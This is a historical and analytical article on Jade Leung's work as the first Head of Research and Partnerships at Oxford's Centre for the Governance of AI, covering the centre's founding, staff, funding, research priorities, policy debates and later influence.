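# Jade Leung's part in building the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford

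## How the centre began, and the job Leung did there

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies how governments, companies and other groups shape artificial intelligence, and how they could do it better. It is now an independent non-profit, but it began as a small group inside the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The political scientist Allan Dafoe directed it in those years. Jade Leung, who was writing a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, became its first Head of Research and Partnerships and left in 2020.

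Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates FHI's opening to 2005 and its closure to April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led it throughout. Its researchers worked on very large questions about humanity's prospects, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far outperform people, made AI one of the best known of these subjects. By 2017 some people at FHI were asking how governments and companies would use such machines and what they would do to each other.

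### From "AI strategy" to a centre

The Future of Humanity Institute at first called this work "AI strategy", meaning the study of how geopolitics, forms of government and long-run trends would affect the development of advanced AI. The institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* lists it as one of four research areas, alongside AI safety, biological risk and "macrostrategy" (working out which considerations matter most for humanity's future).

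Dafoe was then an assistant professor at Yale who had studied the causes of war, including reputation and honour as motives for fighting. He was also a research associate at FHI, where he was helping to build what was then called the "AI Politics and Policy Group". In a 2017 talk at EA Global, a conference series for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good), he gave a reason why engineers could not handle the problem alone. He offered as a plausible conjecture that making an AI system safe may be fairly easy if its developers have time to test the finished system, much as drug companies test a drug before selling it, but close to impossible otherwise. Whether they have that time would depend on whether they are racing a rival company or country, which is a political question.

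Very few people were working on such questions. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe repeated a remark from a recent conference that AI strategy was about where AI safety had been two years earlier. He said his own group had almost a dozen people. Recruitment was already a worry before the centre had its present name. Interest was growing quickly, Dafoe said, but the field was still struggling to build a career path that matched talented newcomers to suitable problems.

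"AI governance" became the main term during 2018. In *AI Governance*, the group's research agenda, Dafoe (2018) defined the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". Dafoe distinguished it from AI safety, which deals with how people build the systems, whereas AI governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. In the Future of Life Institute's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), Leung warned against misreading "governance" as "government". Leung meant the norms, processes and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, including laws, but also a company's reputation, the movement of money and staff, and what the public will tolerate. The group was mainly interested in *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose long-term effects could be as large as those of the industrial revolution.

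The centre's origins slightly predate Dafoe's group. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, traced them to the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which started in 2015 under Bostrom. In its update for the last quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, and invited researchers and administrators to apply.

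The Program became the Centre around the second half of 2018. Dafoe's agenda, dated 27 August, has "Centre" on its cover and "Program" in a footnote. Three days later Creighton was still writing "Program". The transcript of the Wiblin and Harris interview, published in May, already has "Center", but it contains later edits, so it is poor evidence of an earlier change. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI wrote that the new name signalled its past and planned growth. The group stayed inside FHI, and Dafoe signed the report as the group's sole director.

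### Leung's posts, in order

In August 2018 Creighton introduced Leung as a GovAI researcher and doctoral candidate. Leung was already explaining the group's work to outsiders. Leung took Creighton through the current projects and had recently spoken at EA Global in San Francisco about private firms' role in AI.

Leung took up the management post later that year. GovAI's 2018 report describes Leung and Markus Anderljung as "two recent hires" who together filled the equivalent of one and a half full-time project manager posts. How they split the hours is unknown. Dafoe hoped the extra capacity would let the centre grow.

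Grander titles followed almost at once. On 12 December 2018, Oxford Podcasts' *What does AI mean for the future of humanity* (2018) listed Leung as "Head of Partnerships and researcher". By January 2019, the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI* (2019), the participants' booklet for a conference in Puerto Rico, gave the title as Head of Research & Partnerships. "Project manager" may have been the job's formal grade and "Head" the centre's own name for it, which would explain why Leung had both titles within a few weeks. Leung may also have been promoted.

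Leung's title then stayed the same, both in Talks.cam's *Who do we want to control human-level AI?* (2019), the notice for a talk in Cambridge that February, and in the speaker's note to Leung's *Why governing artificial intelligence is our opportunity* (2019), a talk from November. For part of that time, according to the Cambridge notice, Leung combined the headship with work on a doctorate and a role as co-lead of the Rhodes Artificial Intelligence Lab, a consultancy that applied machine learning to social problems. The notice also lists an earlier job as founding chief operating officer of Soul Capital, an investment fund in New Zealand, so Leung had helped to set up an organisation before. Leung finished the doctorate in 2019, the first completed at GovAI.

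Since Leung left at some point in 2020, the headship lasted somewhere between one and two years.

### Whether Leung co-founded the centre

Two short biographies on GovAI's current website differ slightly on who founded it. GovAI's *Jade Leung* says that Leung "helped to co-found and lead GovAI" as Head of Research & Partnerships. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* calls Dafoe "the founder" and mentions no one else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* calls him "founding director".

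Some other biographies don't call Leung a founder. The OECD's *Jade Leung* describes Leung as the centre's "inaugural" head, and Clifford (2021), in *What does history tell us about the future of AI?*, as its "first" head. AI Speakers Agency's *Jade Leung Speaker Spotlight* dates Leung's headship to 2017.

The 2017 date is almost certainly wrong. FHI announced the Program only at the end of that year, Leung was a researcher there in August 2018, and GovAI still counted Leung as a recent hire in its report on 2018. Perhaps Leung first had some connection with the group in 2017, and somebody later attached Leung's best-known title to that year.

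Whether Leung co-founded the centre is harder to settle, because it depends on when the centre began. If it began with the launch of the Program in 2017, the founders were Bostrom and Dafoe. FHI's announcement lists them but not Leung, and Dafoe had been building the group before that, while still at Yale. The research agenda also supports this. Dafoe had a first draft by July 2017, and in the August 2018 version he thanked about forty people for comments, conversations and related work. Leung is among them, but not among the thirteen he thanked "especially".

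But the founding could also mean the point at which a research programme became a centre with managers and a way of bringing in new people. Leung was one of two people in the new management posts, so GovAI's "helped to co-found" is a fair description. Anderljung would then have much the same claim. On the first meaning, Bostrom has a better claim than either, though GovAI's account of Dafoe as founder doesn't mention Bostrom. In *Jade Leung*, a Future of Life Institute profile from Leung's time as head, Leung spoke only of having had the chance to be part of the field's "earliest days".

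"First Head of Research and Partnerships" is the description that the early documents support without any stretching.

### People

The following figures come from GovAI's annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020. Affiliates were researchers linked to the centre whose main posts were often elsewhere.

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | a network, no number given | none yet |
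| 2019 | 7 | 16 | 5, from over 250 applications |
| 2020 | 9 | 21 | 7, about 5% of applicants |

The core nearly doubled in two years, from a very low base. The numbers are a bit less reliable than they look, because GovAI specified "full-time" researchers in 2018 and dropped the word afterwards. Part of the rise also came in the year Leung left. Dafoe's earlier "almost a dozen" must have been a looser count of everyone around the group.

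The fellowship was the centre's main new way of finding people. It began in the summer of 2019, when more than 250 people applied for five places, so it accepted at most 2% of them. In 2020 it had seven places and accepted 5% of applicants, which implies about 140 applicants. Far more people wanted to enter the field than the centre could take, which is the problem Dafoe had described to Wiblin and Harris. Leung and Anderljung had been in their jobs for some months when the fellowship began, and GovAI had hired managers to make schemes like it possible, but it is not known who designed it. GovAI also hoped to draw people from FHI's doctoral scholarships and Research Scholars Program, and in 2020 the political scientists Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart came as senior visitors.

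Most of Leung's colleagues had their own research subject. Jeffrey Ding worked on China. He wrote the 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* and a newsletter of translations from Chinese writers, which had over 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. Ben Garfinkel worked with Dafoe on whether new technology helps attackers or defenders. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, rising investment favoured the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel also re-examined the standard arguments that AI is dangerous and found many of them imprecise. Baobao Zhang, a survey researcher, ran a poll with Dafoe that asked 2,000 Americans what they thought about AI and who should control it.

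Remco Zwetsloot worked on international security, and Matthijs Maas worked on accidents and arms control. Miles Brundage led a widely reported 2018 study of how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, and Carrick Flynn wrote with Bostrom and Dafoe on policy for superintelligent machines. Cullen O'Keefe worked on legal questions, and Peter Cihon on technical standards. Toby Shevlane, who joined in 2019, studied whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it. Brian Tse, a policy affiliate, worked on coordination with China. Leung studied large firms and governments, and the colleague whose subject most clearly overlapped with that was Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, who wrote on American defence policy.

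### Money

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, joined with Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, in making a large gift to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as a whole. The Oxford Martin School's *October 2018 Newsletter* reported the gift. In an advertisement for a Head of Operations, FHI described it as "up to" £13.3 million for technical AI safety, biosecurity, the governance of AI and other fields. GovAI's share is unknown.

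GovAI's 2018 report lists two smaller grants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave $276,000. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund gave $250,000 for work that GovAI shared with Zhang. The Leverhulme Trust was also a supporter that year, as was the European Research Council in 2020, but in the 2019 report Dafoe thanked Open Philanthropy "especially". The centre was quite dependent on one donor, and on an institute whose relationship with that donor was older than GovAI itself.

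Nothing from these years connects Leung with raising any of this money. FHI's Head of Operations was responsible for fundraising and recruitment across the institute, and GovAI relied on FHI's operations staff when it wanted to hire faster. Leung might well have helped to win over donors as head of partnerships, but that is a guess from the title, and the £13.3 million gift was public before the title's first known use.

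### Who did what

The fullest account of Leung's job is the entry in the Puerto Rico booklet. It says that Leung "plays a central role in steering GovAI's research priorities and projects" and "leads on our partnerships strategy", which meant building relationships with important outside people and organisations. The "our" suggests that Leung or a colleague wrote the entry, so it is good evidence of what the job was supposed to be but weaker evidence of its results. The difference between "steering" and "leads" seems important, because Leung led the work on partnerships but steered the research with others, above all Dafoe.

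Dafoe had written most of the research agenda before Leung held any management post. He also signed the annual reports, gave several talks a month in 2018, and co-wrote much of what the centre published. Only the people who took part in the discussions could say which projects the centre took up because Leung argued for them and which because Dafoe did.

Anderljung's role is a little clearer. Anderljung signed the post announcing the 2018 report as Head of Operations & Policy Engagement, and is the contact for prospective researchers and collaborators in the 2019 and 2020 reports. So Anderljung handled the practical running of the centre, and at least the correspondence about joining it. Policy engagement and partnerships are harder to tell apart, since both involve dealing with outsiders, and the two heads may not have divided them clearly.

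All three also did research, sometimes together. Anderljung wrote with Dafoe about what would happen if AI systems needed less data. The Future of Life Institute (2019) published slides from a talk by Dafoe that list Fischer, Leung, O'Keefe and Dafoe on a joint project about the influence the American government and AI companies have over each other. This was close to Leung's own research.

After Leung left in 2020, Alexis Carlier joined the management team as a project manager, the title Leung had held two years before. GovAI's report for that year lists no new Head of Research and Partnerships. It still lists Leung, as an affiliate, on a working paper about how companies use intellectual property in AI.

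## Choosing what to study and whom to influence

In July 2019 an interviewer asked Leung how anyone could make progress on a problem that seemed to require modelling all of human civilisation. Leung sympathised, saying that people in the field were "consistently confused". She thought the field was a couple of years behind AI safety, as Dafoe had a year earlier. But she had a method for deciding what was worth researching.

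### Working backwards from decisions

The method is to identify who is making decisions about AI, or soon will be, find a decision worth influencing, and work backwards to the research that might change it. Leung told the Future of Life Institute that she wanted to be able to explain how a piece of work would affect a decision, or a decision-maker's priorities or strategy. She roughly divided decision-makers into those who develop and deploy AI (companies, labs, researchers) and those who shape the conditions around them, for instance by writing laws or setting expectations in research.

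Leung gave the example of a company, which has priorities and strategies for achieving them. A researcher who thinks the priorities are wrong can try to change them, while one who accepts them can look for weaknesses in the strategies. She suggested that the company might need to coordinate more with others, or think harder about how openly it publishes.

For example, whether a lab should publish a new result depends partly on whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe researched that question. According to GovAI's summary of their paper in its 2019 report, publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but one can't assume the same of AI research. A lab that had borrowed its publication policy from computer security would therefore have a reason to reconsider it. The subject fits Leung's method well, though it is unknown whether Shevlane and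 Dafoe used that method to choose it.

Leung warned that the test would miss a lot of valuable work. Much of the centre's research was descriptive work on which inputs AI progress depends on, where the bottlenecks are and who controls them. She couldn't name a decision that this would influence, but she expected a better baseline to improve later work in several areas. If the test excludes much of the centre's research, it is more a question to ask about a project than a rule for choosing one.

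Dafoe later went further than Leung's caveat in a September 2020 essay. He also traced the value of research to the decisions it eventually improves, but he estimated that perhaps 80% of that value came from things other than written answers, such as expertise, credibility, contacts and newly trained researchers. His example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. Yet the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on bargains, misunderstandings and personalities that no one could have planned for. Dafoe wanted experts who could adapt when such a moment came and whom the people in power already trusted. The 80% is a rough personal estimate, but if it is close to right, asking which decision a paper will change accounts for only a small part of the paper's value.

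### The research agenda, and sorting by stakes

The 2018 research agenda divides the subject by kind of question. Dafoe explained its three parts by comparing AI governance to building a city:

- The *technical landscape* is like the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI could do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe.
- *AI politics* is like the competing wishes of developers, residents and businesses. It covers rivalry and cooperation among companies, governments, researchers and the public.
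- *Ideal governance* is like the master plan. It covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, and the values those institutions should serve.

Leung thought a fair amount of the field's work was in politics, including her own research on large firms and governments.

Dafoe deliberately avoided ranking the topics. He advised researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their skills and interests. He then offered a simpler rule, to begin with whatever interested them most. Leung's test is stricter because it also requires researchers to consider who will use the answer. Dafoe did work backwards, though, from a possible future. He asked readers to imagine a leading lab that expects to reach superhuman ability in areas like cyber-operations and strategy after a big push of 6 to 24 months, and to consider what the lab and everyone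 else would need to have ready by then. His agenda is largely a list of things to find out before somebody has to make decisions in that situation.

The published agenda has no separate part for policy, meaning the concrete measures that would serve the long-term aims. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) quotes an earlier draft's four parts, the last of which was policy. Flynn, who was then managing FHI's AI strategy programme and has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed, also quoted Leung's comment that Flynn's own scheme went straight from strategy research to carrying out policy, with no place for research comparing the possible measures. Leung had therefore read a draft of the essay by September 2017, but Flynn wrote it in a personal capacity, so this is only weak evidence that she already had some connection with the group that year. Dafoe's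 slides, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2019, again included policy as a fourth part. Leung's comment may have had nothing to do with that, since Dafoe had already thought of the category.

Flynn's essay also shows that working backwards was hard in those years because many questions were too tangled to trace to a decision. Flynn called the work of untangling them "disentanglement research". He admitted he was bad at it, so he asked Leung to describe what it should produce. Her suggestions included a model of how the parts of a problem affect each other, and a possible future broken down into hypotheses that don't overlap and leave no gaps.

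By 2019 Leung was also annoyed that people divided AI's problems into short-term and long-term ones. She preferred to ask how high the stakes were, and especially which existing problems would grow more serious as AI advanced. Her examples included automation and privacy. Automation already worried politicians and workers, and much better AI could overturn the whole labour market. People who give up privacy for efficiency now may later give up other basic values in the same way. She wanted to work on such problems early because the rules societies adopt for today's narrow systems will probably still be in place when stronger ones arrive, and because early work teaches people how to govern the later versions.

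This filter is useful because it lets a small centre ignore most current controversies. But to judge that privacy will matter more in twenty years and some other dispute will not, a researcher needs a view of where the technology is going, and that depends on the descriptive work that Leung's other test undervalues.

### Companies

According to the Talks.cam notice for Leung's Cambridge talk, companies are worth studying because the biggest technology firms, along with governments, are the most likely developers of advanced AI, so their goals and limits matter most. Leung (2019) went further in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, a talk from 2018 published the following April. She argued that private AI labs were better placed than governments to lead the early stages of AI governance.

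In the talk, Leung questioned whether states could solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has reasons to hold back. She accepted the usual case for relying on the state, which has legitimate authority, can pass laws, and is responsible for providing what nobody else will. Her objections were practical. AI crosses borders, where a state's authority mostly stops, and laws are written as if technology stood still. Governments also lack the technical staff to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. A lab has that expertise in-house and learns of new results at once, and a multinational company already works at a global scale.

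She did not think companies were kind. She assumed that they care about profit and argued that profit could still push them towards the public good:

- Bad regulation costs firms money, as bans and export controls had in American biotechnology. A firm that acts early, and does roughly what a good regulator would want, may avoid it.
- Public anger costs them customers and staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced protests over their uses of AI, and had responded.
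- Some already govern themselves. DNA synthesis companies began screening customers' orders for malicious purposes voluntarily, and it became US policy a couple of years later.
- Firms need working markets and stable politics, which badly governed AI could destroy.

The DNA case is the best evidence here, because the companies acted before the state did. The point about regulation is weaker. A firm that fears clumsy rules can behave well, but it can also lobby against them, which may be cheaper. The threat also works only if governments can regulate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't keep up.

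Leung's audience found other weak points. One person asked why anyone should trust companies with the largest questions when they hadn't fixed discriminatory algorithms. Leung replied that her model depends on outside pressure, and that bias had perhaps not attracted enough of it. She wasn't certain why, but noted that experts still disagreed about how to measure fairness. Another person contrasted Google's refusal to sell AI to the military with Microsoft's willingness. Leung answered that some companies care about these things and some don't, and that the ones that don't "can get away with it". This is a serious concession, because a few holdouts can make collective action fail.

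The hardest question was why an unelected AI lab's sense of right and wrong would match the public's. Leung began with "I don't know". She then suggested that it might be worth giving up some democratic control in return for speed and better-designed rules. She also suggested that only a handful of labs mattered, so people could try to persuade the founders one by one. She said she hadn't solved the problem of what to do if the founders then went wrong.

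Her conclusion was narrower than the talk's title. She argued that companies would have to lead but would not be enough, because they can't pass laws and independent groups need to check whether they keep their promises. Even so, one reader of the transcript thought she had made a straw man of regulation, saying that it can set the outcome and leave firms to show how they will reach it.

Two or three years after the talk, another reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with it, and Markus Anderljung gave a personal view. The claims that states were ill-equipped and that labs were best placed now seemed weaker to Anderljung, because the European Commission had proposed a broad AI law, companies and governments were under more pressure to act, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy looked like. Anderljung also preferred to consider one area at a time, since companies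 might well be suited to helping draft technical standards but not to advising on American antitrust law. Anderljung agreed that companies have some incentives to act well, and that others can strengthen those incentives, but doubted that they outweigh companies' other incentives, and did not think Leung had believed so in 2018 either.

Some parts of Leung's talk have held up better than others. Her argument was only about the "formative stages" of AI governance, and Anderljung's reply suggests that those stages passed quickly.

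### National security bodies

At a 2018 EA Global workshop, *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, Leung and Seth Baum debated whether people worried about advanced AI should talk to the American defence and security agencies. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and had long experience of nuclear weapons policy.

Leung urged great caution with these agencies because she thought engaging them at that stage could do little good and a lot of harm. Baum described the fear that officials told AI could take over the world and kill everyone would hear only that it could take over the world. How bad that would be depends on whether the agencies could build or seize the technology, and on how they respond to a warning. Leung thought they were more competent than many people assumed. She knew of many precedents for a defence establishment treating new information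 as a route to military advantage, but none for one taking a long-term risk of this kind seriously.

Baum thought the idea of runaway AI was already public. Headlines about it had been appearing for years, some of them because of Leung's own institute, and most officials he met were sceptical of it. So he talked to them about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm, a risk that applies equally to autonomous weapons and superintelligence. He used nuclear weapons to introduce the subject, because people who work with them are used to thinking about unlikely disasters and are extremely careful. For example, the new American stealth bomber would be able to fly without a crew, but Baum expected the air force to keep a human on board whenever it carried a nuclear weapon. He advised newcomers to learn the subject in detail, meet people and build trust over years.

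Leung and Baum disagreed less than it first seems. Leung accepted that trust takes time and that there could be a case for starting early. She also thought it safe to tell officials that AI carries risks, or to explain more exactly what it can and can't do, which was most of what Baum was telling them. She even favoured publishing measurements of AI progress, although the agencies would read them. But she doubted that an outsider could pick the right listeners and then trust the message to reach a decision-maker intact. Baum replied that agencies are full of different people and that the result depends on whom you meet. Neither had an example of such contact clearly helping or backfiring, so their arguments rested mostly on temperament and general knowledge of how bureaucracies behave.

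The centre was cautious about private contact but still addressed the subject in public. In 2018 Leung and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer wrote about the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, according to GovAI's report for that year.

### The United Nations and technical standards

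Leung had spent much of her academic life on global governance, a field she described as fundamentally optimistic about international institutions. She was pessimistic about them for three reasons. They treat states as the actors that matter, which leaves out large companies and the military and security branches of government, the players she considered most important in AI. They have done reasonably well at building norms and preventing the spread of weapons, but AI needs much more cooperation than that. They are also very slow. She expected direct deals, or small clubs of the actors concerned, to achieve more.

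She made an exception for technical standards. International bodies had been fairly good at writing these and spreading them through whole industries, and she had more hope for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) than for the UN's political organs. The centre also worked on standards. In a 2019 report, Peter Cihon pointed out that leading AI labs worried about safety were conspicuously absent from the work at ISO and at IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

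Baum agreed with much of this. Consensus among about 200 countries is rare, and his own survey of projects to build general AI had found most of them in companies and universities. But he thought the UN could still bring countries together to talk, and that informal talks sometimes lead to cooperation without enforcement. Leung asked for an example of such talks changing what a state did, and Baum didn't have one. An audience member suggested the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the gases destroying the ozone layer. Leung answered that states had lost almost nothing by signing it. She contrasted it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, where countries had strong economic reasons to keep polluting, and thought AI would be harder still.

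Baum's best reply was that this depends on which AI a treaty would restrict, since only the kinds that could cause a catastrophe need to be stopped. Leung doubted that anyone could separate these in technical terms, and Baum said that computer scientists would have to provide the answer. The session's most concrete evidence came from a researcher at a multinational company, who said that colleagues in India still could not see some of the code the researcher worked on because of old agreements among developed countries to restrict encryption. International rules can therefore bind a technology company for decades, but these rules came from a fairly small group of countries, which is the arrangement Leung preferred.

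Some people still argue for something larger. During UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for an international AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, arguing that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. Leung's objections about speed and incentives apply to that proposal too, but so does the question about democracy that she could not answer in 2018.

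### Why the centre did little advocacy

Even with the right audience, the centre often had nothing definite to recommend. Leung told Creighton in August 2018 that the team had no near-term policy proposals that were robust and concrete enough. A year later, the centre still did very little advocacy. The windfall clause, a proposal for sharing extreme profits from AI, was a partial exception, though Leung presented it mainly as a way to start a conversation.

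She gave two reasons. The first was that anyone trying to influence decisions has to know what the right decisions are, and she did not think the field knew. The second was that laws and institutions are hard to remove once they exist, so a mistake lasts. Flynn had described a wide consensus on this in 2017. Flynn thought it too early to say whether governments should loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI lab, or make developers strictly liable for accidents, and pointed out that it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

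One of Flynn's readers argued that if early choices are hard to undo, silence is risky too, because less careful people will make those choices and gain influence by being there first. By 2019 Leung had moved closer to this view. She told the Future of Life Institute that something would fill the gap whether or not her colleagues took part, and that the field had probably put too little effort into existing policy discussions, partly because its members disliked slow and frustrating work.

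She also worried that the field dealt too much with a few private labs. There were good reasons to talk to them, since they were building the technology, but she suspected that people also chose them because they were nimble and familiar, and thought in similar ways. In the 2018 talk, by contrast, the small number of important labs had been an advantage, and the apparent good sense of some founders a cause for hope. She had no firm alternative, and wasn't sure she wanted people to follow every UN discussion, where she saw "a lot of noise and very little signal".

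### Partnerships and events

The centre's partnerships were slightly more varied than that worry suggests. In 2018 its staff joined three working groups of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded to discuss good practice with academics and campaigners. The groups dealt with safety-critical AI, with fairness, transparency and accountability, and with labour and the economy.

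In 2019 the US government asked for comments on its role in setting AI standards, and GovAI led a joint reply with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. GovAI credits the reply primarily to Cihon. This work was close to what Leung recommended, because it addressed a known decision-maker who was about to make a decision, on a subject where she thought formal institutions could be useful.

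Visitors that year included the economist Anton Korinek, the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, and the team from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The centre also held public events in Oxford. Two DeepMind researchers, Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, spoke about fairness in machine learning. Michael Horowitz spoke about autonomous weapons, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier about the security of computers that can act physically. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, spoke about the effects of new technology.

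GovAI's reports do not identify who arranged the visits and events, or who brought the centre into the Partnership's working groups. Leung is an obvious candidate because of her title, but the reports credit her by name only with her own research and appearances. Her appearances included a panel in Paris on what happens when AI fails, and a talk at EA Global in San Francisco on how to see the impact of AI strategy research.

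## What the centre changed in AI governance

GovAI claims in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, an advertisement for a training programme, that its 2018 research agenda "helped define and shape the nascent field of AI governance". The claim is promotional but plausible. According to *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review on the Institute for Law & AI's website, research agendas and course syllabi increasingly structure the field. GovAI published an agenda and a syllabus on AI and international security in 2018, when the field was very small, and a syllabus on China in 2020.

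The review also warns that much of the field's important work is unpublished, and guesses that its own coverage is at most 70%. Much of GovAI's important work was unpublished too. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel wrote a number of internal documents on the arguments for AI risk, many of which went to Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder. Outsiders could not tell whether these documents changed which projects got money. The public record therefore probably misses some of the centre's influence, while the centre has a strong incentive to play up the rest in its annual reports.

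### Research that other people used

GovAI reported that more than 50 outlets covered the 2018 study of malicious uses of AI, though press coverage doesn't prove much. Miles Brundage led the study, which GovAI and FHI "incubated and largely prepared". It surveyed the threats and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit them.

A whole team at GovAI now works on the same problem, with much more exact methods. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) summarises a study by Luca Righetti of what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti concluded that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Eleven outside reviewers reached similar middle estimates, though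 all the forecasts were very uncertain. Brundage's 2018 study shows that the centre took misuse seriously early, but it did not necessarily lead to Righetti's, since by 2025 AI companies were testing their own models for such dangers and he had plenty of other reasons to choose the subject.

Jeffrey Ding's report on China reached decision-makers more directly. Ding used an index he had devised to compare countries' AI potential, and compared China's plans with its earlier technology programmes. He later lectured to Washington policy circles at Georgetown University, and in 2019 he and Helen Toner testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI, according to GovAI.

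Whatever influence the centre had in Washington, it didn't win the argument over whether to treat AI as a zero-sum race between America and China. Ding, Toner and Remco Zwetsloot had warned against doing so in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and much of the effective altruism movement, from which the early field drew many of its people, came to support such controls.

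The influence of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article on "structural risk" is harder to trace because it offered a way of thinking rather than a finding. People in AI safety usually divided the dangers into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that AI can also change political and economic conditions so that competent, well-meaning people feel pressure to take bad risks. For example, a company that wants to test a model for longer may release it early because a rival is about to release one. Existing rivalries can also help cause what looks like a simple accident.

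GovAI researchers returned to this problem in a 2025 study of AI companies' safety policies. They raised concerns about policies that let a company relax its precautions because a competitor has released a similar model. This is a good example of a structural risk, and it shows that the idea is still useful inside the centre, though it is less clear how far the idea spread outside it.

The survey of American opinion has the plainest line of descent. For Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the polling company YouGov helped to question 2,000 Americans. The main results were:

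- 82% agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed.
- Respondents considered all 13 of the governance problems in the survey important for companies and governments to manage.
- Trust in the government bodies, companies and mixed groups that might develop or manage AI was low to moderate, and it varied a lot between organisations.

The 82% figure is less informative than it looks, since few people would say they want a powerful technology managed carelessly. In a separate report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Baobao Zhang wrote that Americans agreed on careful management but not on how to regulate facial recognition, social media algorithms or autonomous weapons. The figures on trust are more useful to a policymaker because they concern who should manage the technology.

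Zhang continued this research with Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and Kevin Wei in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys of officials from 2022 and 2023. Dreksler also worked on a GovAI database of more than 200 studies of attitudes to AI. The centre therefore helped to start a line of research, though partly by continuing to employ people to do it.

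Two smaller pieces of work from 2020 fit Leung's advice to start from a decision. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun to require every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society. Dafoe, Markus Anderljung, Toby Shevlane and several outside researchers quickly wrote a guide to these statements. GovAI counted over 14,000 views of the guide, and the conference received roughly 12,000 abstracts. Not every view came from an author who had a statement to write, but the guide reached a known audience when it needed help.

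GovAI also answered the European Commission's consultation on AI policy that year. Five years later Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can meet their duties under the AI Act. The clearest connection between the early centre and the law is Anderljung's continued work on the subject, rather than the original submission.

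### Where the people went

By 2020 much of the centre's network worked elsewhere. Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe were at OpenAI, and Peter Cihon was at GitHub. Zwetsloot, Toner and Carrick Flynn were at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown that advises on technology and national security. Zwetsloot worked there on how America could train and keep AI specialists, a narrower and more practical subject than structural risk.

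The table compares posts around 2020 with those in late 2026, mostly as GovAI's *Team* page gives them.

| Person | Around 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI's director | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, Google DeepMind |
| Ben Garfinkel | GovAI researcher | GovAI's executive director |
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI manager and researcher | Principal researcher, GovAI |
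| Joslyn Barnhart | Senior visitor, GovAI | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Toby Shevlane | GovAI researcher | Chief executive of Mantic, an AI forecasting company |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | Director of research, Institute for Law & AI |
| Helen Toner | CSET | Interim executive director, CSET |
| Jeffrey Ding | GovAI researcher | Assistant professor, George Washington University |
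| Brian Tse | GovAI policy affiliate | Founder and chief executive, Concordia AI |

This is a remarkable record for a group that had nine core researchers in 2020, but the publication totals in its annual reports overstate what the centre itself produced. GovAI listed OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 among its affiliates' publications for 2019 because Brundage was one of the seven authors. The next year it included a large report on trustworthy AI, but noted that OpenAI researchers had led the work and that only 9 of the 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates. The 2020 list also includes a paper on whether votes for women make democracies more peaceful. GovAI was open about who worked where, so readers can exclude these items.

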